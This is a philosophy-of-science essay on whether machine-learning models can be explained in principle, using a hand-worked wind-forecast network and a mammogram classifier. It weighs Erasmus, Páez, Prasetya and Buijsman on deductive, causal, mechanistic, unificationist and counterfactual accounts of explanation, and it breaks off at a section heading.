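# Can machine-learning models be explained in principle? The arguments from correlation, complexity and idealisation

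## What it would mean to explain a learned model

In machine learning, developers specify how a program should adjust itself to examples, and those adjustments determine what the program does. The result is a trained model. Trained models read X-rays, translate text and predict the shapes of proteins. The most successful are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetical units, and even their developers often cannot say why a network gives a particular output. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) attributes this opacity to the complexity of the systems and to the fact that people train them instead of programming them. A research field called explainable AI (XAI) has developed to address the problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the field's formal start to a 2016 programme of DARPA, a research agency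 of the US Department of Defense. Philosophers of science have asked the more basic question of whether trained models can be explained at all, in the sense that physics explains the pressure of a gas.

Those who doubt that learned models can be explained give three reasons. The first is that correlations do not explain, and machine learning searches for correlations without any theory that would supply causal relations. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, attribute this objection to Srećković and colleagues. The second, which Páez presses in *Axe the X in XAI*, is that the variables that matter inside a network are hard to isolate, so an explanation has nothing definite to refer to. The third is that the simplifications that work for gases or populations, such as treating molecules as points without size, have no sound counterpart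 for a trained model, because nobody knows which parts of it one can safely misdescribe. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) disagree. In *What is Interpretability?*, they hold that neural networks are already explainable in the ordinary scientific sense, because added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

### A network worked by hand

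A neural network takes in numbers, passes them through layers of units and outputs one or more numbers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units between the input and the output are called hidden only because of their position.

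Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, A and B, and one output, y. Let the inputs be barometer readings in two towns, in hectopascals above 1,000, and let the output be a forecast of the wind between them on some arbitrary scale. The weights are invented for the purpose and tidier than training would make them, and all biases are zero:

A = max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂)

B = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)

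y = 0.5A + 2B

For readings of 3 and 1, unit A computes 6 − 2 = 4 and passes on 4. Unit B computes −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, which the bend turns into 0. The output is 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 2. For readings of 1 and 4, A computes −6 and passes on 0, B computes 1.5 and passes it on, and the output is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If both readings are 5, the output is 0. A few more cases make it plain that the network computes the gap between the readings, |x₁ − x₂|, whichever town has the higher one.

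We can inspect every number in this network, but no single one represents the gap. Each weight's contribution depends on the other weights. If the last weight changes from 2 to −2, the network computes x₁ − x₂, a signed difference, so unit B plays a different role even though its own weights are unchanged. Different sets of weights can also produce the original network's outputs. Doubling the two weights into A and halving the weight out of it leaves every output the same, as does swapping A and B along with their weights.

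In real cases a procedure called gradient descent sets the weights, not a person. It starts from random values and shifts them in small steps that reduce the error on known examples. Suppose that on the day with readings of 3 and 1 the recorded wind was 2.6, where the network's forecast was 2. Unit A passed on 4, so raising its outgoing weight by a small amount raises the forecast by four times that amount. The squared error changes at a rate of 2 × (−0.6) × 4 = −4.8 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.01 the procedure adds 0.048 to the weight, which becomes 0.548, and that change alone moves the forecast to 2.192. The procedure also adjusts the weights into A in a similar way, but it leaves B's outgoing weight unchanged because B passed on 0. Many such steps produce weights that work, but none of the steps gives any weight a purpose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic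 Interpretability* (2025) likens the result to something grown, which researchers must study much as natural scientists study things they did not make.

Lillicrap and Kording note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines. After training, the full set of weights and operations completely describes the network, but Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

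*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports how much language models could learn about neural networks from their weights alone. The models received about seventeen thousand weights as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the network. OpenAI's model Astra reliably reconstructed the layout of the games that the networks encoded, but missed the mechanics, such as which action whacks a mole. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, recovered the mole game's three-by-three grid in 3 of 10 runs. Seventeen thousand weights is very few compared with the millions that Buijsman and Durán give as typical and the trillions they give for the largest networks.

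### What there is to explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. If someone asks why a window shattered, the shattering is the explanandum and the thrown rock belongs to the explanans. For a trained model the request is less clear, because several things could be the explanandum. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, lists the components: a system in the world, a dataset sampled from it, a function from inputs to outputs, a model that computes the function, and the optimisation procedure that set the model's parameters. Some of these can help explain others, so a request to "explain the model" is incomplete until someone specifies both the explanandum and the explanans.

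The narrowest thing to explain is a single output, such as why the network forecast 3 when the readings were 1 and 4. This is called a local explanation. It might give every step of the calculation or just cite the difference between the readings. Often the person asking has a contrast in mind. For example, someone whom a model has turned down may want to know which nearby input values would have changed the decision. Räz warns that narrowing the question this way can hide what matters, such as whether anyone should have used the model at all.

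A global explanation, such as "it computes the gap" for the wind network, covers the model's whole behaviour. Local explanations follow from it, because anyone who knows the whole function can deduce each output and answer each question like "what if the reading had been 2?". Erasmus and colleagues illustrate the relation with a network that outputs the absolute value of its single input. For positive inputs, that network returns the input unchanged, which is a simpler explanation but covers fewer cases. Similarly, the wind network computes x₁ − x₂ wherever the first reading is higher. Räz adds that deducing local explanations from global ones is of little use for large networks, because the function is often too complicated for anyone to grasp, and people rely on approximations or single what-if cases instead.

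A further question is why training produced this function, which the finished weights don't explain. *Understanding understanding* (2020) notes that a network trained from another starting point, or on the same examples in another order, ends up with different weights. It is also unclear why many networks mostly do well on new examples when they have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, which ought to let them memorise the training examples and fail on new ones. Räz finds several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer. Mathematicians have partial results. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that certain bounds from learning theory, though loose, help explain why networks often generalise better when they train on more data.

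Last, one may want to explain the phenomenon that the data describe, here the wind. Buijsman and Durán report that Srećković and colleagues distinguish process explanations, which account for how a model reached a prediction, from phenomenon explanations, which account for the thing predicted. Accurate prediction does not by itself provide a phenomenon explanation. According to Perrakis and Sixma, whom Buijsman and Durán quote, AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the folded shapes of proteins, accurately predicts a single-chain fold of haemoglobin that would never exist on its own in nature. The network predicts the result of folding but does not explain the physical process. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that scientists outside computer science ultimately want to understand the phenomenon, and care about the inside of the model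 only as a means to that.

### Truth, simplification and understanding

Many philosophers hold that explanation is factive, meaning that every statement used to explain something must be true. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez 2020) gives the usual argument for this condition. Without it, the theory of phlogiston (a substance that burning matter supposedly gives off) would count as having explained combustion.

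An explanation has to be understandable as well as true. Räz points out that one could answer any question about an output truthfully by citing the entire model, its training data and its training history, but nobody could take all of that in. An explanation can be simplified by abstraction or by idealisation. Abstraction leaves out detail without saying anything false. "The output is the gap between the readings" is an abstraction from the wind network, since it omits the two hidden units and is still correct for every input. Idealisation deliberately states something false to make a system tractable or understandable. "The output is the first reading minus the second" is an idealisation, since it is false whenever the second town has the higher pressure, but it may be useful if that seldom happens. Räz accepts idealisation as standard scientific practice and asks that people label it, but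 observes that they tend to drop the labels when they use the result in later work.

Much of explainable AI uses surrogate models. A surrogate is a simpler model, often a short list of rules or a weighted sum, that people build to imitate a complex model and then read in its place. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the original model computes. Erasmus and colleagues mention one common measure of it, the squared difference between the two models' outputs, summed over the inputs.

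That yardstick can mislead, as the wind network shows. If both readings vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the surrogate of the form a + bx₁ + cx₂ with the smallest average squared error is the constant ⅓, with b and c both zero. Its average squared error is 1/18. The formula x₁ − x₂ is exactly right for half of all inputs, but its average squared error is ⅓, six times as large. Anyone who read the better-scoring surrogate as an account of the network would wrongly conclude that neither barometer matters.

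The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted by Páez, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Afroogh and colleagues build the same idea into their definitions. The argument holds for surrogates that really are approximations, but a short description can still be faithful. For example, |x₁ − x₂| matches the wind network's output on every input and is shorter than the network's list of parameters. The formula omits the intermediate steps by which the network computes that output, so we have to ask whether an explanation is faithful only to the outputs or also to those steps.

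Understanding, unlike explanation, is a person's grasp of how a thing works. People show it by making correct predictions and answering what-if questions correctly, so Páez treats it as an ability. Erasmus and colleagues use the difference between explanation and understanding to defend their position. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by tissue density. They say one of its classifications can be explained by listing every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that picks the most probable class, since the classification follows from these by deduction. Hardly anyone would understand the list, but they still count it as an explanation, because people differ in what they can understand and whether an explanation exists cannot depend on those differences.

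Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, object that the separation of explainability from interpretability is "rather stipulative". They observe that computer scientists who strive for explainability evidently don't think they already have an explanation. In a later chapter, Räz requires an explanation to be grounded in fact and also graspable in principle, after suitable training. Disagreements over whether networks are explainable can therefore be partly about whether a truth that no one can grasp counts as an explanation.

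### Causes in the world and causes in the model

If someone tampers with the barometer in the first town so that it shows 6 instead of 3, while the other still shows 1, the forecast jumps from 2 to 5. The wind does not change, because tampering with a barometer does not change the difference in air pressure that drives it. Setting a variable to a chosen value in this way and watching what changes downstream is called an intervention. This one shows that the reading affects the model's output but does not cause the outcome in the world. A factor can also affect the wind without affecting the forecast. Hills between the towns slow the wind, but flattening them would not change the forecast for given readings, because the network has no input for hills.

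People confuse these questions because the word "cause" applies to both. Páez distinguishes them. One can look for the cause of a trained model's prediction whether or not any real causal link underlies that prediction. But if one uses a model to look for the causes of a real phenomenon, the features it relies on must reflect the causal structure of the world. Afroogh and colleagues note that "explanation" in explainable AI generally refers to "how a model works, not how the world works".

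Explaining the wind network therefore takes different evidence from explaining the wind. We can find out whether a reading affects the forecast by running the network twice with different values for that reading. To find out what moves the air, we need experiments or a theory of the atmosphere, however many times we run the network. A good forecasting record isn't enough either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three things that can lie behind an accurate prediction: a genuine causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accidental regularity in the training data. The barometers would be a case of stable correlation, which is useful for forecasting as long as nobody tampers with them.

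### Three meanings of "impossible in principle"

The claim that nobody could explain a trained model, even in principle, is stronger than the claim that nobody can do it yet. The stronger claim can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The claim that a learned model cannot be explained can mean that no true explanation exists. This is hard to defend for a single output without further argument, because the output follows by arithmetic from the inputs and the weights. Defenders of the claim have to show either that this arithmetic is not an explanation, perhaps because it contains no laws or causes, or that the thing worth explaining is something other than the output.

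It can also mean that true explanations exist but are all too long for a person to follow. Beisbart and Räz apply to deep networks the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a computation is opaque when it has too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. At one weight per second, a person could read the game network's seventeen thousand weights in under five hours, but a trillion weights would take almost 32,000 years. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes this kind of argument when it claims that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable "even in principle". It grants that every decision derives completely from the model and its input, but objects that a useful explanation must be simpler than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. Whether such an explanation exists depends on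 the model, and one does exist for the wind network.

Finally, the claim can mean that a short, true explanation exists but no feasible computation would find it. Suppose a model has 100 yes-or-no inputs, and a proposed one-line explanation says that three of them determine a certain output whatever the values of the other 97. Checking this by brute force would require running the model on every setting of those 97 inputs. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁹ settings, so this would take about five trillion years at a billion runs per second. Methods that exploit the structure of a particular model can be much faster, and which kinds of model allow such shortcuts is a mathematical question.

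## Philosophical arguments: do theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks?

Whether a network's output has a true explanation depends on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, find little connection between that debate and research on explainable AI. Erasmus and colleagues try to connect the two by arguing that four well-known accounts of explanation each apply to neural networks as they would to any other scientific phenomenon. Páez wrote *Axe the X in XAI* largely to argue that none of the four accounts applies to neural networks.

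### Four accounts and one mammogram

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that rates the density of breast tissue. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer, and radiologists sort mammograms into four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built the network on ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images. It has 17 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a last layer that turns the results into a score for each category. The researchers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 of the mammograms for training and 8,977 for testing. On the test images, the network agreed with the radiologists 77% of the time across the four categories and 87% of the time when choosing only between dense and non-dense. In clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94%.

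According to the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature without which the deduction would fail. For example, we can explain why a steel ball moved by citing the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone brought a magnet near the ball. Erasmus and colleagues deduce a mammogram's rating from the numbers for the image, the network's weights and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The weights and the rule take the place of laws.

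Hempel later added the inductive-statistical account for events that statistical laws make more probable but not certain. For example, a woman's mutated BRCA1 gene explains her breast cancer because women with the mutation are more likely to develop it. Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to the network's accuracy rather than to a single rating. They treat details of the training process as the statistical laws and the nature of the dataset as the particular facts, and argue that together these make accurate ratings probable.

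On Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, from 1984, we explain an event by showing where it fits in the causal structure of the world. A causal process runs continuously through space and time and can carry a mark, as a sound wave does. A causal interaction occurs where two processes meet and change each other, as when a sound wave and its inverted copy cancel out. In the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues count feeding in the image and each layer's operations as processes, and the signals between units as interactions.

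The new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that regularly bring it about, without gaps, from a starting condition to a final one. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, with ribosomes and RNA among the entities and binding and movement among the activities. In the mammogram example, the entities are units and layers, the activity is signalling, the starting condition is an image in a configured network, and the final condition is a rating. The description could continue down to the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues stop at the units because mechanists end a description at the level their discipline treats as unproblematic.

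### The indefeasibility thesis

Any of these explanations would be enormous for a real network. Erasmus and colleagues hold that added complexity leaves a phenomenon as explainable as before. They call this the indefeasibility thesis and defend it for each account of explanation in turn. Suppose a law and some facts entail an event, and someone replaces the law with a hundred narrower laws that jointly entail it. The deduction becomes tedious, but it is still valid and based on laws. Similarly, a causal explanation with more processes is harder to follow but still causal, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

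The inductive-statistical account is a harder case for Erasmus and colleagues, because extra facts can lower the probability of the event. They say that the explanation then becomes less successful but the event no less explainable. This fits badly with their own summary of the account, on which the mutated gene could not explain the cancer if it made cancer less likely. Suppose a drug cures 90% of patients, but only 10% of those with a resistant strain, who would recover more often without it. Once we learn that a patient has the resistant strain, the drug no longer explains her recovery. But the explanation fails because of the particular fact we learned, and adding facts would not by itself have made it fail. Their thesis therefore survives, since it concerns complexity as such.

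A premise can also be irrelevant. Suppose someone casts a spell on table salt and then drops it in water. We could explain why it dissolves by saying that all hexed salt dissolves in water and this salt is hexed. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the spell has nothing to do with the result. Erasmus and colleagues concede that adding claims about hexing to an explanation makes it worse, perhaps much worse, but hold that it is still an explanation. They add that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way.

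The thesis is only that a phenomenon which has an explanation does not lose it when the explanation grows. Páez takes it to be a stronger claim, in essence that everything is explainable. But a small network could still be unexplainable for a reason unrelated to size, for example because no law covers it. So the thesis doesn't settle whether networks are explainable, and Erasmus and colleagues need at least one of the four explanations of the mammogram network to be genuine.

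### Are weights laws?

Páez argues that the claim that opaque models are explainable is either trivial or false. He considers it trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since something must have produced it, and false if "explanation" means a true text that somebody could write down. Erasmus and colleagues also reject the trivial reading. Some philosophers hold that explanations are things in the world, not descriptions of them, which would make every existing network explainable, but Erasmus and colleagues think that nobody who calls for explainable AI is asking for that. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone could write a true text that explains an opaque model.

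Páez mainly objects that the deductive-nomological text contains no laws. Hempel insisted that laws are general and not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". A list of weights seems to be a long conjunction of particular facts, such as that one weight is 2 and another is 0.5. Páez concludes that "there is nothing general in a trained ML model", which is only an artefact that serves one purpose.

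Earlier in the same chapter he relies on nearly the opposite premise. He argues there that the four accounts cannot supply global explanations, because they explain single events, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they had no solution to the problem of explaining laws. He says a trained model allows infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, and is therefore "akin to a law of nature" rather than a single fact. If that is right, a trained model does have something general in it.

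The wind network from the previous section shows how both remarks can seem true. The values of its six weights are particular facts, but the statement that it outputs |x₁ − x₂| for any two readings covers an unlimited number of cases, including ones nobody will ever run. Unlike the law of gravitation, that statement concerns a single artefact. But Kepler's laws, as he stated them, also concerned the planets of a single sun, and we still call them laws.

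Erasmus and colleagues would do better not to call the weights laws. When astronomers predict where Mars will be next month, the masses and positions of the planets are conditions, and the law of gravitation is the general premise. We can likewise treat a network's weights and the input image as conditions, and the rule by which every unit turns its inputs into an output as the general premise. This rule isn't specific to any particular network or weight. But it is mathematics rather than a law of nature, so the resulting explanation isn't quite what Hempel had in mind.

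Páez also doubts that any lawlike statement could connect a network's inputs to its outputs, because networks are nonlinear. The effect of one input depends on the others, so it can't be worked out separately as it can in a linear system. In the wind network, raising the first reading by 1 raises the forecast by 1 if the first town has the higher pressure, but lowers it by 1 if the second town's pressure is higher by at least 1. The formula |x₁ − x₂| still captures this interaction. Nonlinearity therefore does not rule out such formulas, though it makes them harder to find, and a large network may have no short one.

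His remarks on determinism also conflict with each other. In the section on deductive explanation, he says it is impossible to think of deterministic laws that connect inputs with outputs, because no class of inputs will produce the correct decision every time and because repeated sampling sometimes gives a different decision. In the next section, he rejects statistical explanations based on the weights because "the trained model does not behave stochastically". The second claim is correct for an ordinary classifier. In the first, he confuses correctness with regularity. A network that labels the same photograph of a cat "dog" on every run is deterministic even though its answer is wrong.

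Some of the variation Páez has in mind comes from the methods people use to explain a model. LIME, for example, makes random variations of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, so two runs of LIME can give different explanations of the same model. Other systems, such as language models, have chance built in. A language model usually picks each next word at random, but only after the network has computed the probabilities, which are the same each time for the same text apart from small rounding differences. Páez allows in a footnote that some models are deterministic, but thinks their limitations make them unsuitable for most real-world uses. The mammogram network looks like a counterexample, because a hospital put it to use and, once trained, a network of this design applies fixed arithmetic to each image.

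### Can anyone check the weights?

Páez's other objection concerns factivity, the requirement that everything in an explanation be true. To meet it, he argues, somebody must be able to establish that the weights an explanation lists are the real ones. He thinks nobody can, because there is "no direct access" to the hidden layers and because many different settings of the weights perform about equally well. He cites the textbook definition by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, on which a model is identifiable if a large enough training set can rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Deep networks are usually not identifiable in this sense. Páez grants that a true description exists, but he places it in what the philosopher Karl Popper called World 3, the realm of abstract contents, where it is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

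The wind network fails the test too. Rescaling the weights around unit A can leave every forecast unchanged, so no one could work out the actual weights from a record of readings and forecasts, however long. But programs read every weight each time the network runs, and anyone who has the file can see that the weights into A are 2 and −2. Failure of identifiability in the textbook sense therefore limits only what we can infer about the weights from data.

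Páez has a better case when the model belongs to someone else. A customer who sends images to a company's server and gets ratings back cannot inspect the weights, or even confirm that the company used the same model twice. But the owner could solve this access problem by publishing the weights. Even people who can read every weight face a harder problem, because several different algorithms may fit the same weights equally well. Researchers have studied this problem with experiments on small networks.

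### Reliability, signals and causes

Páez's reply on the inductive-statistical account is his strongest. Suppose we ask why a network labelled a picture "cat", and someone answers that it labels nearly all pictures of cats correctly. That answer gives us a reason to expect the label, but it only restates the network's reliability and doesn't explain how the network reached this output. Páez also points out that Erasmus and colleagues changed what is being explained from a single output to a rate of accuracy, and that they never show how details of a training process could be statistical laws.

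But a network's accuracy can need explaining too. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives the example of facial recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin. The training photographs were mostly of people with light skin, and making the dataset more representative significantly reduced the gap. The imbalance in the training data explains the gap well, but the explanation's strength comes from what happened when developers changed the data, so it owes little to Hempel's idea of deriving an event from a statistical law.

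Against the two causal accounts, Páez argues that talk of "signals" in a network is only an analogy. Salmon had in mind things like colliding particles, which exchange energy or momentum, whereas units in a network exchange numbers. An analogy can help someone to understand, but it is not a true description, so it fails the factivity condition. The computer's electronics contain real causes, but Páez says there is no way to match them with the mathematical operations in the hidden layers, citing Juan Durán's argument that each run of an algorithm uses a different set of physical elements in the machine. He rejects the new mechanists' account for much the same reason, because they distinguish entities and activities by physical properties and locations, and a network considered as mathematics has neither.

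Computers would be useless if nobody could match electrical states with numbers. Engineers design chips so that particular voltage patterns represent particular numbers, and a programmer can find the place in memory that holds the output of unit A and overwrite it. Durán's point about different physical elements doesn't rule out explanation either. A cell uses different ribosomes each time it builds a protein, and biologists still explain protein synthesis by what ribosomes do. They describe a type of arrangement that many different sets of parts can realise.

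Researchers who study the internal workings of networks have largely sided with the mechanists. They call their attempts to reverse-engineer what a network computes *mechanistic interpretability*. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes networks as complex systems made up of many mechanisms, by analogy with the brain, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) classes the field's explanations as causal and mechanistic. These researchers' use of the word "mechanistic" does not prove Páez wrong, but he needs an argument against them that would not also count against biologists.

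### What does a list of weights explain?

Páez's objections to the mammogram explanations are mostly weak, but that does not make the explanations good. The weakest part of Erasmus and colleagues' case is the list of weights. The explanation of every rating, right or wrong, contains the same list, and only the numbers for the image change. If the developers had left the network untrained, with random weights, we could deduce its ratings from a list of the same length, and on this view we would have explained them just as well. So the account does not distinguish a network that has learned about breast tissue from one that has learned nothing.

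The list also contains irrelevant premises. When the readings in the wind network are 3 and 1, unit B passes on 0, so its outgoing weight could be 2 or 2 million and the forecast would still be 2. The weights into B could also be quite different, as long as its sum stayed at or below zero. Half of the six weights therefore contribute only the fact that B stays off, and the list doesn't distinguish them from the others. For this forecast, B's outgoing weight is as irrelevant as the spell on the salt. Any network that uses this common nonlinear function has such irrelevancies whenever one of its units outputs zero, although Erasmus and colleagues deny that networks contain them.

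Some researchers would have a more general reason for denying that the list is a good explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* connects good explanation with compression, or describing many observations briefly by exploiting regularities in them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly values explanations for how much they compress and for conveying understanding that generalises. The formula |x₁ − x₂| is short and covers every forecast, whereas a reader given a complete list of weights still has to find any regularity in it.

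Erasmus and colleagues can reply that an explanation may lack these virtues and still be an explanation, just as it may exist without anyone understanding it. In their terms, people want *interpretation* from explainable AI, meaning the process of turning an explanation into a more understandable one. The position is consistent, and they admit that it obliges them to accept many unsatisfying explanations.

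Counting a list of weights as an explanation may be a bigger problem than Erasmus and colleagues allow. They rejected the view that explanations are things in the world because it made networks explainable in a sense nobody had asked about. The same complaint applies to a list of weights, since a radiologist who asks why the network rated an image as dense is not asking for millions of numbers. If the list counts, every computer program is explainable. Critics who call networks unexplainable are usually asking whether there is a shorter account of what mattered, and Erasmus and colleagues postpone that question to the search for interpretations.

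### Unification

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the indefeasibility thesis for all four accounts but points out that the thesis fails on a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. On this account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them. Newton's laws, for instance, have blanks for masses, positions and velocities, and by filling them in different ways we can derive the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles or the tides. A set of patterns unifies better when it covers more phenomena, contains fewer patterns, and has stricter instructions for filling the blanks. Without strict instructions, we could "unify" everything with a pattern as empty as "P; if P then Q; therefore Q".

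On this account complexity matters directly, because a longer list of premises unifies less. Prasetya finds that the mammogram network is strict, since only the numbers for the pixels may fill its blanks. But it covers only ratings of breast tissue, and it needs a huge number of premises, one for each weight. He concludes that it gives no unifying explanation, unless we could derive the weights from a smaller set of principles.

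Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that unification is a matter of degree and is a property of whole theories. Kitcher's derivations are all deductions, and Prasetya has granted that complexity does not undermine deductive explanations. They say a derivation from a less unifying set may advance our understanding less but is still an explanation. They also find some unification in AI research. Researchers use gradient descent to analyse many different systems, and one design, ResNet-18, can sort images into more than a thousand categories.

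The first part of this reply concedes too much. If any degree of unification is enough, the derivation about hexed salt also counts as an explanation, since it belongs to a set of arguments that unifies a little. Kitcher's method of comparing sets could then no longer exclude bad derivations.

Gradient descent seems to supply the smaller set of principles that Prasetya asks for. Given the starting weights, the mammograms in the order they were used and the rule for adjusting the weights, we could derive every weight in the finished network. The rule is short, and the mammograms are only inputs to it, as the masses of the planets are to Newton's laws. This derivation would explain where the weights came from, but it would not bring a radiologist any closer to knowing what the network responds to in an image.

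Prasetya's count of premises can also be disputed, but his conclusion holds for a unit-by-unit description of the network. He treats each weight as part of the pattern. If we instead take the rule for a single unit as the pattern and let the weights fill its blanks, a few patterns cover the whole network and many others. Those patterns are no longer strict, however. As Erasmus and colleagues themselves note, neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so a pattern that accepts any weights rules out almost nothing. Prasetya's conclusion then rests on the lack of strictness instead of the number of premises. It would fail if someone found a short description of what the network computes that also held for other networks.

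### Mathematical explanations

Buijsman agrees with Páez that accounts like Salmon's do not apply directly to trained models. He gives a similar reason, which is that models are mathematical objects and so have no causes. Unlike Páez, he concludes that explanations of models are mathematical explanations. A model approximates a function, and most people who ask for an explanation want to know about that function. Models are also software, and several philosophers regard software as an abstract specification that many machines can carry out. If a faulty memory chip made the computer running the wind network output 7 for readings of 3 and 1, we would say that the computer had gone wrong, because the network's forecast for those readings would still be 2.

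This is convincing when we ask why the network assigns "dense" to a certain image, because the question is about a function and the answer is the same on every working computer. It is less convincing when we ask why a screen in the hospital showed the word "dense" on Tuesday morning, which was an event with physical causes that could include a faulty chip. When the machine works properly, the two explanations correspond, so the choice between mathematical and causal explanation often makes little practical difference.

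The mathematical view does help explain facts about models that no list of weights would explain. Buijsman borrows the idea of explanation by constraint from the philosopher Marc Lange. A mother with 23 strawberries cannot divide them equally among her three children, however she tries, because 23 is not divisible by 3. His machine-learning example uses three measures of fairness between two groups: both groups receive positive results at the same rate, the model identifies the same share of true positives in each, and it identifies the same share of true negatives in each. Apart from special cases, no model can satisfy all three.

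A small calculation shows why. Suppose that 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men carry a disease, and that a test flags 90% of carriers and clears 90% of non-carriers in both groups. It flags 36 carriers and 6 non-carriers among the women, which makes 42 positive results, but only 18 and 8 among the men, which makes 26. In general, if b is the share of carriers in a group, t the share of carriers that the test flags and f the share of non-carriers that it flags, the rate of positive results is

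bt + (1 − b)f

When t and f are the same for both groups but b differs, the rates can match only if t = f. In that case the test flags carriers and non-carriers equally often, so it is worthless. This explains why developers who repair a model by one measure keep finding that it fails another. The explanation is true and short, and it applies to every trained model, however large, without reference to its weights. Anyone who claims that nothing about trained models can be explained needs a reason for not counting this as an explanation.

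Buijsman explains single outputs by *counterfactual dependence*: the output would have been different if the input, the training data or some internal part had been different. Such claims are awkward in pure mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5, but in machine learning we can usually run the model on another input. Counterfactual dependence has a problem with direction, though, because equations can be read both ways. The readings closest to 3 and 1 (by straight-line distance) that would have produced a forecast of 3 instead of 2 are 3.5 and 0.5. In this sense the readings depend on the forecast, but nobody would say that the forecast explains them. Buijsman takes the direction of explanation from the fixed order in which a program runs. The computer calculates the forecast from the readings, and changing the forecast afterwards leaves the readings as they were. He accepts that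 this does not work for explanation by constraint, which has no order of execution, and that different kinds of explanation may get their direction from different sources.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) is based on counterfactual dependence. On his view, we explain something by showing how it would have changed under interventions on other things. Neither Páez nor Erasmus and colleagues adopt this account or give a strong reason against it.

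Woodward defines an intervention by four conditions, and Buijsman checks whether changes to a model can meet them. Suppose we overwrite unit A's output in memory to learn how the wind network's forecast depends on A. First, the overwriting must change A. Second, it must act as a switch, so that A no longer depends on the readings. Third, it may affect the forecast only through A. Fourth, it must be independent of anything that affects the forecast by a route other than A. Buijsman finds that changes to a model can satisfy all four conditions once we replace "cause" with "dependence".

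The third condition is the one that prevents mistakes. With readings of 3 and 1, A outputs 4 and the forecast is 2. Overwriting A's output with 0 lowers the forecast to 0. We could also bring A to 0 by changing the readings to 1 and 4, but that would switch on unit B and make the forecast 3. Someone who used the second method to study A might wrongly conclude that turning A off raises the forecast.

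Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's account aside because he wants explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying" than those of the older accounts, which they regard as a matter of quality. But whether the forecast changes when we overwrite A does not depend on whether anyone finds the explanation satisfying. They could adopt this part of his account and keep the indefeasibility thesis, since adding dependences to an explanation does not remove the ones already in it. It would also let them discard premises that make no difference to the outcome. Salt dissolves whether or not anyone hexes it, so the explanation can leave out the hex. For readings of 3 and 1, it can likewise leave out B's outgoing weight, because the forecast stays at 2 whatever that weight is.

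Páez thinks a counterfactual theory would have suited networks better than the four accounts did, but he has reservations. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, she learns how to change the output but not why it changes. Nobody has a principled way to choose the distance measure that determines which alternative counts as closest. He also argues that counterfactual claims need laws or a fully specified causal model to support them, while many current methods assume that the inputs vary independently.

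These are good objections to giving the applicant one isolated what-if statement, but not to describing a whole pattern of dependence, as |x₁ − x₂| does for the wind network. Páez's demand for a fully specified model is also easier to meet than he suggests if we want to explain the bank's model, because the program specifies how every number in it depends on the others. Nobody has a complete model of the applicant's life, where earning more might mean moving house or changing jobs. She needs one to decide what to do, but we can explain how the bank's model reached its decision without it.

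On Woodward's account, we can also choose our variables, intervening on single weights or units or on combinations of them. In the wind network, the quantity 0.5A − 2B always equals the first reading minus the second, although no single unit represents it. To set it to −3, we overwrite A with 0 and B with 1.5. The forecast becomes 3, as we would expect if the network ignored the sign of the difference. With this one variable, we can answer every what-if question about the readings without mentioning the six weights. For a network with billions of weights, only experiments can show whether such variables exist.

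## Philosophical arguments: does idealisation work for trained models as it does for nature?

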